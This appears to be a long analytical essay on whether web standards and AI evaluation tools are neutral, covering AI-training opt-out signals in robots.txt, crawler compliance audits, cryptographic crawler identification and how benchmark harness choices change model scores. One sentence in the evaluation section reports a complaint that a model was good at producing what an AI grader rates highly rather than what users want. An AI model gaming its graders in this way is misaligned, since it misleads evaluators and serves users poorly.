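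Two studies by economists tested whether these differences affect the standards themselves. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe examined why the IETF slowed down between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. He used the share of mailing-list messages from commercial addresses to measure how much money a working group had at stake. Groups with more commercial participants took longer to agree on standards-track documents, but not on informational ones, which go through a similar process but don't set standards. This suggests that companies were fighting over who would gain from a standard, not just working on harder problems.

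Simcoe and David Waguespack used a natural experiment in *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011). When the IETF received unusually many new Internet-Drafts, its announcement emails replaced some authors' names with "et al." This happened to both well-known and obscure authors. Drafts by well-known authors were more likely to become RFCs, but hiding the names removed up to three quarters of their advantage. Readers had been using the names to decide which drafts deserved attention. The effect disappeared among proposals that had already passed some screening, so the IETF seems to judge a text on its merits once people read it closely, but unknown authors have trouble getting people to do that.

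The AI Preferences group began as a fairly small circle, growing out of a September 2024 workshop that people attended by invitation after submitting a position paper. Nottingham worked for Cloudflare and his co-chair Krishnan for Cisco when the group started. *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, a public listing from April 2026, names three authors for the group's two adopted documents: Keller of Open Future, Thomson of Mozilla and Gary Illyes of Google, who works with Thomson on the draft that attaches preferences to content. None of the three works for a publisher, a library or an artists' association. Cooper reports that people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active in the group, while OpenAI has contributed very little.

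The IETF also publishes attendance lists for its meetings, with the affiliation each person gives. These lists can show that a company sent five people and a photographers' union sent none, but not who spoke, who drafted the text outside the meetings, or whether a consultant was there for a client.

Small organisations have still had some influence. The vocabulary began as a think tank's proposal, and publishers got the AI Use category back after losing it twice. The process is open enough for an organised group with a salaried expert to change a text, but most of the people whose work the signals describe lack that kind of representation, and publishers may not speak for them. Noble, for instance, defends readers and researchers who use automated tools, and their interests often conflict with publishers' interests.

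### One more name in robots.txt

On 30 October 2026, four companies acted before the group had finished. Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, told the mailing list about a new Internet-Draft for stating a preference about AI training in robots.txt. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published posts the same day promising to support it. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Kelley wrote that Anthropic had already started building support.

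Kelley's draft adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. It adds a name, which Kelley calls a policy token, that goes where a crawler's name would normally go. A newspaper's file might look like this, with the last three lines taken from the draft's own example:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first group asks all crawlers to stay out of the subscribers' pages. The second group names a token that no crawler uses as its name. A company that supports the token looks up that group the way a crawler would, and treats the result as a preference about training. Only the first rule in the group matches a news article, so the newspaper has refused training on it. Both rules match a picture in the press kit, but the rule with the longer path takes precedence, so the newspaper has allowed training on the picture.

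The token, like the working group's vocabulary, covers how content is used but not whether it is fetched, so the newspaper needs a separate rule to keep a training crawler away.

The working group's mechanism is a new line, "Content-Usage", where a site writes, for example, "train-ai=n". Deployed crawlers can't use it yet because their software doesn't recognise the line. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) explains that Google's parser, for example, drops any line it doesn't recognise. Every robots.txt parser can already find a group by name and compare paths, so a company only has to look up one more name and pass the result to whoever assembles its training data.

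Kelley's method also has limits. The asterisk, which addresses all crawlers in robots.txt, never matches the token. If a site has blocked all crawlers, or listed thirty AI crawlers one by one, its robots.txt therefore contains no preference about training until the site adds a group for the token. Kelley acknowledges that this is true of every existing robots.txt. The draft is also written for people who run servers. A photographer whose pictures are on someone else's platform cannot edit its robots.txt. The working group's vocabulary, by contrast, is meant to work with other ways of attaching a preference too.

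### One line, several meanings

Kelley takes the definition of AI training from the working group's vocabulary, whose wording the group is still discussing. Even so, the four companies have announced different plans for the same line.

| Company | When support starts | What a refusal will do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Aims for early 2027 | Stops training and also grounding in Gemini, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended |
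| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Stops training; a separate preference covers grounding |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Stops training; existing rules for its crawlers still apply |
| Anthropic | Work has started, no date | No details announced |

Grounding means giving a model retrieved content while it answers a question. Sites could already use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to control both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps and in a service for business customers. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post in which John Mueller of Google wrote that the company would treat a refusal under the new token as a refusal of Google-Extended. So a newspaper that uses the new token to refuse training will also disappear from Gemini's grounded answers and lose any clicks they bring. It can avoid this by explicitly allowing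 Google-Extended, but Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to keep grounding and refuse training. Google's ordinary search results are unaffected, and its AI Overviews have a separate opt-out.

Microsoft gives sites separate controls for AI training and AI search grounding. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, quotes its promise that sites can refuse either or both and remain eligible for Bing's search results. Sites will set the grounding preference page by page, and Microsoft will treat a page with no stated preference as allowing grounding. A middle option lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use a page but withholds it from the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

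Some sites could lose protection they already have. Microsoft has treated two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as objections to AI use, and will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. Pages without a new preference will then count as available for grounding until Microsoft crawls them again. Once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page. Sasson points out that a publisher who converts a few pages first would expose all the others.

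OpenAI has not explained what it will do if a site allows its training crawler, GPTBot, by name but refuses training through the token. Google's rule for such conflicts is that the specific instruction overrides the general one. This is a sensible engineering rule and gives sites some control, but it differs from the working group's rule that the most restrictive statement applies.

These plans show that a shared definition does not settle what a signal means in practice. Kelley's token is about training, but at Google it will also apply to a use that the definition excludes. A publisher that depends on traffic from Gemini may therefore decide not to refuse training. Phillips (2026) concludes in *One Signal, Three Decisions* that publishers still have to manage training, grounding and search separately for each company, and can't check whether any company complies.

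### Why there is no preference for search

Many publishers want to allow search but refuse training, and the token lets them express only the refusal. Cooper finds the omission of search notable because the two companies that run nearly the whole web search market had both signed up. Kelley could have borrowed the working group's nearly settled definition of search, as he did its definition of training.

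Mueller says sites can benefit from the training definition now, while discussion of the rest of the vocabulary continues. This is a fair reason for leaving out AI use, which the group was still arguing about, but a weaker one for leaving out search. According to the IETF's minutes, participants in March worried that sites that refused training would drop out of search results, and some called this an "imbalance of power". Google and Microsoft have now promised that this won't happen. But a promise in a company's blog post leaves the company free to decide what counts as search, whereas a shared category would have tied it to somebody else's definition.

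Cooper adds that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference. The four companies offered a common control over training, which publishers had largely stopped hoping to prevent. They left grounding, which publishers still hoped to charge for, to each company's own rules. The companies may have chosen training only because it was easier to define, and nothing public shows that they chose it for commercial reasons.

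### A usable opt-out or a rule written by the firms it governs

The token clearly improves on the present situation for small sites, because an owner can write three lines instead of tracking the name of every new crawler. Four of the largest AI developers have promised to read those lines. The working group had not yet produced anything a crawler would follow. OpenAI invited other providers to honour the signal. Meta has not committed to it, though a spokesperson expressed strong support for publishers' ability to state preferences.

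*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, called the firms' joint backing of a draft that the IETF had not reviewed "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also objected that the draft treats training as permitted until a site refuses. This second objection is probably right in practice wherever the law allows training, because the companies again decide what it means when a site gives no signal.

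Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent sites, called the token "window dressing". He noted that the four companies had not promised to stop buying material from other firms' scrapers or using public collections such as Common Crawl. A company could therefore keep its word and still get an article from somebody else after the publisher had refused. Bannister still thought the token was worth having as one more control.

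Abu-Fadel also cites figures from ScalePost, a firm that tracks crawlers on more than 50 publishers' properties. The four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt. That low share isn't good evidence that they ignore the file. It amounts to 1.5 million requests, or roughly a thousand a day for each property, and a crawler needs to fetch the file only about once a day. The figures don't show whether the crawlers then followed the file's instructions.

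The procedural complaint is harder to answer. Cooper notes that people submit more than a thousand individual drafts a year, and Kelley's had no more standing than the rest. A year earlier, the IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) had also proposed preferences for training and search. It too was an individual draft, due to expire in April 2026, but the big AI companies did not jointly promise to read it. Because a photographer does not run a crawler, the same ten pages would have changed nothing if she had written them.

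The working group received the proposal on the day three companies announced they would support it, so its members could not influence the design before the companies committed to it. Mueller wrote that the proposal reflected feedback from publishers, civil society groups and regulators, and that may be true of the general wish for a simpler opt-out.

Engineers can reasonably answer that the IETF has always valued working code over documents. Robots.txt itself spread that way. If companies had to wait for consensus before trying a signal, they could block it just by arguing about it. The group can still adopt Kelley's draft, fold it into the attachment document, or ignore it and choose another design.

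But deployment will change the debate inside the group. In Resnick's example, an existing body of working code was reason enough to prefer protocol X over an untested Y. If thousands of sites add the token and four companies read it, anyone who later argues for a different mechanism will be told that the token already works and the alternative is untested. That would be technically correct, but the four companies would have created the conditions that made it correct. Cooper expects that the token could become the usual way to signal training preferences regardless of what the IETF decides. Okolo and Raji claim more broadly that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set de facto standards that other countries must then adapt to.

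European law could give the token more weight. Mueller called the proposal consistent with the EU's code of practice because the code recognises robots.txt. The code covers other formats if a standards body has adopted them, or if rights holders use them widely and people have generally agreed on them through an inclusive process. The token's supporters can say that it is simply robots.txt, but if a regulator treated it as a new format, wide use alone would not be enough, and how the companies introduced it would matter legally.

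The IETF's general meeting in November did not change the draft's status. On 28 November, Phillips still described it as an individual draft with no formal standing. None of the four companies had made its plans depend on the group's approval.

### Seats at a European table

The European Union gives some interests a formal place in its standards work. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC, two of its recognised standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's official journal, a company's system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. The standards are formally voluntary, but a company that doesn't use one has to prove its compliance some other way.

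National standards bodies choose JTC 21's delegates and experts, usually from national committees that mirror the European one, so individuals cannot join directly. Some of these bodies charge for a place. The national bodies also vote, and larger countries' votes count for more in the final approval. Organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests at European level may attend and comment, partly with EU funding, but cannot vote. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to involve civil society and people with expertise in fundamental rights.

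In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 and classified 55 per cent as coming from companies or consultancies. Civil society made up 9 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

The 55 per cent figure doesn't directly measure power. Experts don't vote as individuals, so a company with four of them doesn't have four votes. Some consultants may work for public bodies or small firms, and counting them all with industry makes the corporate share look larger. A committee that writes test methods also needs people who have built AI systems, most of whom work for companies. But the experts do the drafting before any country votes, and a national delegation that receives three hundred pages can approve them,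 reject them or send comments, but will seldom rewrite them. That makes nine per cent a small share for the people expected to notice when a definition of acceptable risk overlooks someone.

Deadlines have weakened even these safeguards. By October 2025 the standards were late, so CEN and CENELEC let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed publication after one successful vote, without the usual second vote. Companies needed the standards to prepare for the Act, and delay harmed both them and the public. But the people with the least influence over the drafting lost a chance to object.

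A consumer organisation has a recognised role at JTC 21 that it would not have at the IETF, where nobody has to check whether consumers are represented. The IETF is much easier to inspect from outside. Its drafts, minutes and mailing lists are public, so anyone can trace when a category was removed and who asked for the removal. JTC 21 does not publish its working drafts or a list of its experts, so a campaign group had to compile the count.

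## Whom do crawler signals and identity checks help or hurt?

An AI company that obeys robots.txt gives up pages that a rival can still take by ignoring it. Whether the file is neutral in effect depends on which sites refuse AI crawlers and which crawlers comply. Most of the evidence concerns robots.txt because the newer signals for AI have hardly any track record.

### Which sites refused

The best-known audit of refusals is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data comes from. It examined about 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample included the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each dataset, or 3,950 after overlaps. Another 10,000 were chosen at random from the ten million domains that all three datasets share. The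 audit used old copies in the Internet Archive to track how each site's robots.txt changed from 2016 to April 2024.

The audit measured text in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. It counted a site's tokens as restricted if the site's robots.txt completely shut out at least one of seven organisations (five AI developers and two non-profit archives). Restricted sites supplied about 1 per cent of the tokens in the three datasets in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 per cent in April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year.

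These figures overstate what any single company lost, since a site that blocked only OpenAI counted in full. Among the largest sites in C4, refusals covered 25.9 per cent of tokens for OpenAI, 13.3 per cent for Anthropic, 9.8 per cent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 per cent for Meta. Owners can refuse a crawler by name only if they have heard of it, which favours less famous developers. About 4.5 per cent of sites got the name wrong, refusing two crawlers that Anthropic said it did not own but not the one it ran.

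News sites changed most. By April 2024 nearly 45 per cent of the tokens from large news sites were restricted, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. Small sites hardly changed, and only 3.4 per cent of the random sample had a restrictive file. The large sites were about ten times as likely to carry advertising, so they had more income to protect. Owners of small sites may not have minded AI training, or may not have known they could object. Longpre and colleagues declined to treat the lack of a restriction as consent.

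Later studies summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that the surge in refusals slowed and that a small but rising number of sites explicitly invite AI crawlers. One of them, by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. A company that respects every refusal may therefore collect less reliable news, which hurts the people who use its chatbot, among others.

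### Which crawlers obey

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a compliance test that Duke University researchers ran on the university's own websites in early 2025. They recorded visits by 130 crawlers that identified themselves. On one busy site, they replaced robots.txt every two weeks with a stricter version. The first version allowed nearly everything, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third limited them to one section of the site, and the last banned them from every page. A crawler may always fetch robots.txt itself, so under the full ban an obedient crawler would request only that file. Each score below is the share of a crawler's requests that the rules permitted.

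| Crawler | Operator | One section allowed | Full ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0% | 3% |

Average compliance across all types of crawler fell from 62 per cent for the delay to 26 per cent for the full ban. Fifteen of the 47 crawlers in the full-ban test never fetched robots.txt. Some programs that load pages through an automated browser, often with no indication of who runs them, ignored the ban almost completely.

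The scores don't always show bad faith. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a robots.txt names Googlebot but not Applebot. The university had exempted Googlebot from the ban, so Applebot may have been following its published policy. Impostors also distort the results, because any program can call itself Bytespider. And the results come from one university's sites in early 2025, so the same companies' crawlers may behave differently now. Still, the differences between crawlers are too large to assume that a line in robots.txt affects them all equally.

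### Who can refuse and who can pay

Artists who post their work on a platform can't edit its robots.txt, and this affects a lot of material. Longpre and colleagues estimated that sites made up mainly of users' contributions supplied about 28 per cent of the tokens in C4 and nearly 40 per cent in the other two datasets, though with wide margins of error.

Platforms can also profit from refusing crawlers. In early 2024 Reddit agreed to let Google use its users' posts, for a reported 60 million dollars a year. That summer it changed its robots.txt to disallow crawlers in general. This protected Reddit's licensing income, but a small developer that couldn't afford such a licence could now collect the posts only by ignoring the file.

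A rich company can thus pay for access after a refusal, while a poorer company that honours the refusal goes without. A company that ignores refusals loses little unless somebody blocks or sues it. A signal that applies equally to all companies can therefore still strengthen the largest ones, though this doesn't make refusals unfair, since a newspaper has no duty to subsidise start-ups.

Blocking crawlers also hurts non-profits such as Common Crawl, which keeps a public archive of web pages. Among the largest sites in C4, refusals of Common Crawl covered as many tokens as refusals of Anthropic. Sites block the archive because AI companies train on it, but researchers in many fields also use it, and more than 10,000 articles cite it. With a preference about use, like those in the IETF's draft vocabulary, a site could refuse training without blocking the archive, but this would work only if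 everyone who downloaded the archive respected the preference.

### When search and AI share a crawler

A newspaper can block GPTBot without affecting its place in Google's search results. But Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, for ordinary search and for its AI search features. These include AI Overviews, which are summaries above the usual links, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. Google handles more than 90 per cent of searches in the United Kingdom, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*, so few publishers could realistically block Googlebot.

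Publishers did have a partial remedy. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* says that the company's older limits on excerpts also apply to AI Overviews. A newspaper could use these limits to keep its text out of the summaries, but its ordinary search results would then lose their excerpts too.

Publishers that stay in AI summaries can also lose visitors. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026) cites figures from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches that produced an AI summary and in 15 per cent of those that did not. They clicked a source inside the summary only 1 per cent of the time. Some of this gap may reflect the kinds of question that trigger a summary, but it explains why publishers wanted a separate opt-out for AI summaries.

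On 3 June, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) on Google. Google must let anyone who publishes on the web withhold content from both the training and grounding of its generative AI without leaving search. It may not lower a site's ranking for refusing. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how often people see and click their content in AI features.

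Google extended its new control worldwide on 31 August 2026. *The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026), a summary of the rules, gives 3 December as the main deadline, with three more months for a page-level control. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that, on 2 November, Google had nothing to announce about more data.

Few publishers seemed eager to use the control. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the head of one publishing company as saying that "everyone is holding off" until they know how many readers the AI features send them. The control is a single switch, so a publisher that wants to leave AI Overviews must leave AI Mode too. If one newspaper opts out, Google can still write a summary from its competitors' articles, and the newspaper then loses its mention in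 the summary and may not get its readers back.

Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Palmieri and Hufnagel made Cloudflare's case for separation in *Google's AI advantage*. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers and would benefit from having a separate one to block. Supporters said separation would make it easier to check whether Google complied. The CMA replied that a second crawler would fetch many pages twice, and that even a small cost to each site would add up across the web. It relied partly on Google's cost estimates, which several publishers disputed. Even with separate crawlers, publishers would have to trust Google not to use the copies it collected for search in its AI products.

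The CMA's rule does not require Google to pay for content, a limit that Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* calls critical. The CMA expects the power to refuse will help publishers negotiate payment, and says it may act again if needed. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether publishers could refuse Google's AI features without becoming less visible in search. The investigation has no legal deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*.

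### How a crawler proves who it is

Websites can block crawlers that ignore robots.txt only if they can recognise them. A crawler normally sends its name with each request, but anyone can copy that name. Sites also keep lists of known crawlers' network addresses, but addresses change, and unrelated customers of a cloud company may share one. In *Web Bot Auth*, Nottingham (2025) asked the IETF to form a group to identify crawlers cryptographically instead, and the IETF approved the group that autumn.

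Suppose a university team runs a crawler to study how local newspapers report crime. Under the main proposal, the crawler would identify itself to a newspaper in four steps.

1. Key: the university creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own domain.
2. Signature: for each request, the crawler uses the private key to compute a signature that covers the newspaper's domain name and an expiry time. It sends the signature along with the address of the public key.
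3. Check: the newspaper's server looks up the public key and uses it to test the signature. An impostor can copy the crawler's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Copying an old signature doesn't help for long, because it works only for that newspaper and soon expires.
4. Decision: the newspaper sends the page, slows the crawler down, asks for payment or refuses.

The group's charter, published on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, covers only the first three steps. It excludes systems for rating crawlers and vocabularies for stating what a crawler is for. A valid signature therefore shows who is requesting a page, but not whether they will train a model on it. The charter also requires the group to write about its effects on the openness of the web and to avoid creating bottlenecks.

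This design, too, provides a mechanism and leaves policy to others, and it does well on neutrality of justification. It also protects honest crawler operators from impostors who damage their reputations. But the fourth step determines most of the effects, and each site will take it in its own interest.

### The dispute over "neutral protocols"

The EFF argued in June 2026 that companies were turning the IETF's "neutral protocols" into tools for making money from access to the web. It objected to both the AI preference signals and Web Bot Auth. Sites that admit only crawlers on an approved list can demand payment from everyone else, or exclude competitors and dissidents. The EFF worries most about researchers, archivists and start-ups that can't pay, and about sites blocking investigations into themselves.

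Sarah McKenna, who runs the web-scraping company Sequentum, had told an IETF meeting much the same. In her slides, *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot Auth Implications* (2025), she predicted that sites would block their "opponents". Walmart might block Amazon, and the social network X might block the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. McKenna has a commercial interest in open access, but the second example is realistic. X sued the group in 2023 over research that involved scraping its site, and a judge dismissed the case the next year. If crawlers had to sign their requests, and the signatures reliably identified them, X could block a group's crawler without going to court.

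The EFF's case is stronger against Web Bot Auth than against preference signals, because Web Bot Auth helps sites prevent fetching, while preference signals can only discourage some lawful uses.

Site operators also have a strong case, and the EFF accepts much of it. Crawlers use bandwidth and processing power, which cost money, and heavy crawling has taken sites offline. On the Duke websites, two crawlers, one from the Chinese search engine Yisou and one from Apple, made more than 30 per cent of visits. Wikimedia, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of its page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly request popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, but bots also request obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres.

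An overloaded site that can't identify crawlers tends to use cruder defences. It may block a whole range of network addresses, or make every visitor solve a puzzle, which burdens disabled readers and people on shared connections. A signature might help the university's crawler get through more easily, but that depends on whether signing remains optional, because a site that admits only approved signatures would turn away an honest crawler that nobody has heard of.

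McKenna noted that companies such as Akamai and TollBit already sell ways to charge crawlers, and asked what problem a standard would solve. That can be an argument for or against a standard. Sites will discriminate between crawlers with or without the IETF, and an open standard at least lets a small crawler use the same method as a large one. But Lessig's complaint about web labels also applies, since a shared format makes it easier to exclude crawlers and sites will probably do it more often.

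### Identification without a name

In July 2026, Eric Rescorla, who had criticised the preference vocabulary, and Richard Barnes of Cisco proposed an alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. They observe that a site often needs to know only that a crawler will behave, not who runs it. Their proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which they describe as an early version that has had little security analysis.

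Under this scheme, the university first registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor checks that the university meets its published policy and issues a signed endorsement. When the crawler first visits a newspaper's site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the crawler holds an endorsement from that anchor and hasn't already used it at this site during the current period. The site, or a service acting for it, then issues a credential for a limited number of requests.

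The newspaper learns which anchor vouched for the crawler but can't tell the university from that anchor's other customers. It can limit how fast each crawler works, but it can't use the credential to block only the university or to link the crawler's visits. Walmart couldn't use such a credential to single out Amazon, although a site might still identify a crawler by its network address.

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site such as a newspaper could no longer audit a particular crawler or ban one that had misused its articles. A low registration fee would let an abusive operator register many times and multiply its limit, but honest amateurs couldn't afford a high one. One sample policy in the draft charges 100 dollars, which is trivial for Google but could stop a student.

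Anchors would also gain some of the power the scheme takes from sites. Crawler operators would want only a few anchors, to avoid registering hundreds of times, but a crawler rejected by all of them would have no other anchor to turn to. A large network company could act as an anchor for the sites it hosts and refuse an operator on all of them at once. Having many anchors with different policies would reduce this danger, but it would also let sites sort crawlers into smaller groups, making individual crawlers easier to identify.

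### Was open crawling neutral?

The older web came close to neutrality of treatment, though it was less neutral than the EFF's phrase "neutral protocols" implies. A server would usually send the same page to a student's program as to a search engine's crawler, and robots.txt allowed access unless an owner objected. But the file has always let owners favour crawlers by name. At the university's request, the Duke experiment exempted eight crawlers from its strictest rules, most of them from established search engines. The operator of a new search engine would have had to request an exemption or rely on someone noticing its crawler.

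Open crawling also had uneven effects. Anyone could copy the web, but only organisations with enough storage and computing power could do much with the copy. Sites paid to serve the pages. Many accepted this because search engines sent them visitors, but that exchange is less attractive when a chatbot answers the question itself. The old default also rests on a contested belief that people should be free to reuse whatever others publish openly. Many researchers and librarians hold that belief for good reasons, but a photographer who never expected her pictures to train an image generator may not share it.

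Each arrangement therefore burdens different people. Open crawling makes sites pay for heavy traffic and gives publishers little bargaining power. Signed identity helps sites and the companies that can buy access, but it hurts unknown or unwelcome crawlers. Anonymous credentials would relieve overloaded sites and protect most of the researchers the EFF worries about, so they are the most even-handed of the three if the anchors are fair. They would do much less for a newspaper that can easily handle the traffic but wants AI companies to pay for its articles. The newspaper could charge anonymous crawlers a standard fee, but it could not charge Google more than it charges the university.

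## Do evaluation harnesses measure models without taking sides?

A model has no single rate of correct answers until somebody decides how to ask the questions and what counts as an answer. This makes an evaluation harness different from an instrument such as a hygrometer, since air has a certain humidity whether or not anyone measures it. Test scores still look more objective than a website's decision about which crawlers to admit, because a harness gives every company's model the same questions and counts the answers by the same rule.

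Two harnesses are especially widely used. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the lm-evaluation-harness, which many developers and academics use to compare models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released a harness called Inspect in 2024. In both, whoever writes a test specifies where the questions come from, how to present them to the model and how to score the replies.

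### Following one question through a harness

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reproduces an MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4". Another option is C, "via hexokinase".

The harness first puts the question into a prompt template, the fixed text around it. One template names the subject, another starts with the word "Question:", and a third puts "Choices:" above the options. A student would ignore these differences, but they can change a model's output. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes in formatting alone could move one Llama 2 model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. A template that suits one company's model may therefore lower the score of another's.

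Next, the test's author decides how many solved examples to show before the question. MMLU normally uses five. The examples show that the reply should be a single letter, which helps a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. A model trained as a chatbot needs them less, so leaving them out tends to favour chatbots.

The author also decides which tools the model may use. If the model can search the web, it can look up GLUT4, and the question then tests research skills more than knowledge of biology.

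The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of getting this kind of question right on each independent try. With one attempt, it scores 60 per cent. With five, it scores 99 per cent if it needs only one success, 68 per cent if it needs at least three, and 8 per cent if all five answers must be right. Inspect supports several ways of combining repeated attempts. A criminal trying to break into a computer network may need only one success, whereas a hospital wants the right answer every time.

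The harness then has to find the answer in the reply. If the model writes "Glucose enters through GLUT4, so the answer is A", a program that reads only the first character will find a G and mark the reply wrong. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the lm-evaluation-harness reports two scores. One accepts a number only if it follows four hash marks, as in the examples, and the other takes the last number in the reply. The correct reply "She earned 72 dollars" fails by the first rule and passes by the second, while "She earned 72 dollars in 8 hours" fails by both because the last number is 8.

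By default, Inspect gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, and 0 for a wrong or missing answer. For questions without a fixed answer, an evaluation can use another model as the grader, whose preferences then affect the result. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

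Finally, the harness averages the results. MMLU has 1,534 questions on professional law and 100 on abstract algebra. Suppose one model gets 80 per cent of the law questions and 60 per cent of the algebra questions right, and another gets 70 and 90 per cent. The first model scores higher, by 79 per cent to 71, if every question counts equally, but the second scores higher, by 80 to 70, if each subject counts equally.

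An engineer can defend any of these choices without wanting one company to win. But technical reasons often leave more than one option open, and the engineer has to choose between them.

### One model, three scores

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on MMLU than Meta had reported. Hugging Face ran the same questions through three pieces of software: the MMLU creators' own code, Stanford University's HELM, and the lm-evaluation-harness as it stood that January. Scores range from 0 to 1, and random guessing would give about 0.25.

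| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B beat its rival Falcon-40B with two of the programs and lost with the third. The two small models also changed places.

The templates differed slightly, and the programs also read the answers differently. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM let the model write a token and checked whether it was the right letter. Hugging Face gave the example of a model whose most likely next token was "Zygote", but which preferred the correct letter to the other three. The original code would mark the model right on that question,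 while HELM would mark it wrong.

The lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, which can favour short ones. Suppose the correct answer, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", is eight tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.004. If the wrong answer, "via hexokinase", is four tokens long with a probability of 0.3 each, it comes to 0.008 and scores higher. Adjusting for length reverses the result, because the correct answer has the higher probability per token. The test's author has to decide whether to adjust.

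Hugging Face considered whether the fairest method might be the one that gives models the highest average score, since it would show more of what they can do. But comparing the probabilities of only the four answer letters rules out every other reply, which may help weak models too much. Companies that sell access to closed models also don't always reveal these probabilities, so the method could leave some models out.

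EleutherAI's contributors changed their code to match the original code's results. Stanford's researchers later tried to remove the remaining differences by rerunning MMLU on the major models with the same five examples per subject and publishing every prompt and reply. Even then, they gave Claude different prompts from the ones they used for every other model, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024).

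### 100 per cent or 70 per cent

Newer tests often require a model to take hundreds of actions, which gives the harness more influence. The biggest dispute of 2026 was over ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March. A model plays unfamiliar puzzle games on a coloured grid and must work out the rules and the goal itself. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge to test how efficiently a player learns something new. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline.

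OpenAI was surprised when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, so it investigated the official harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plan behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise a long record instead of cutting it. With both features switched on, the model scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

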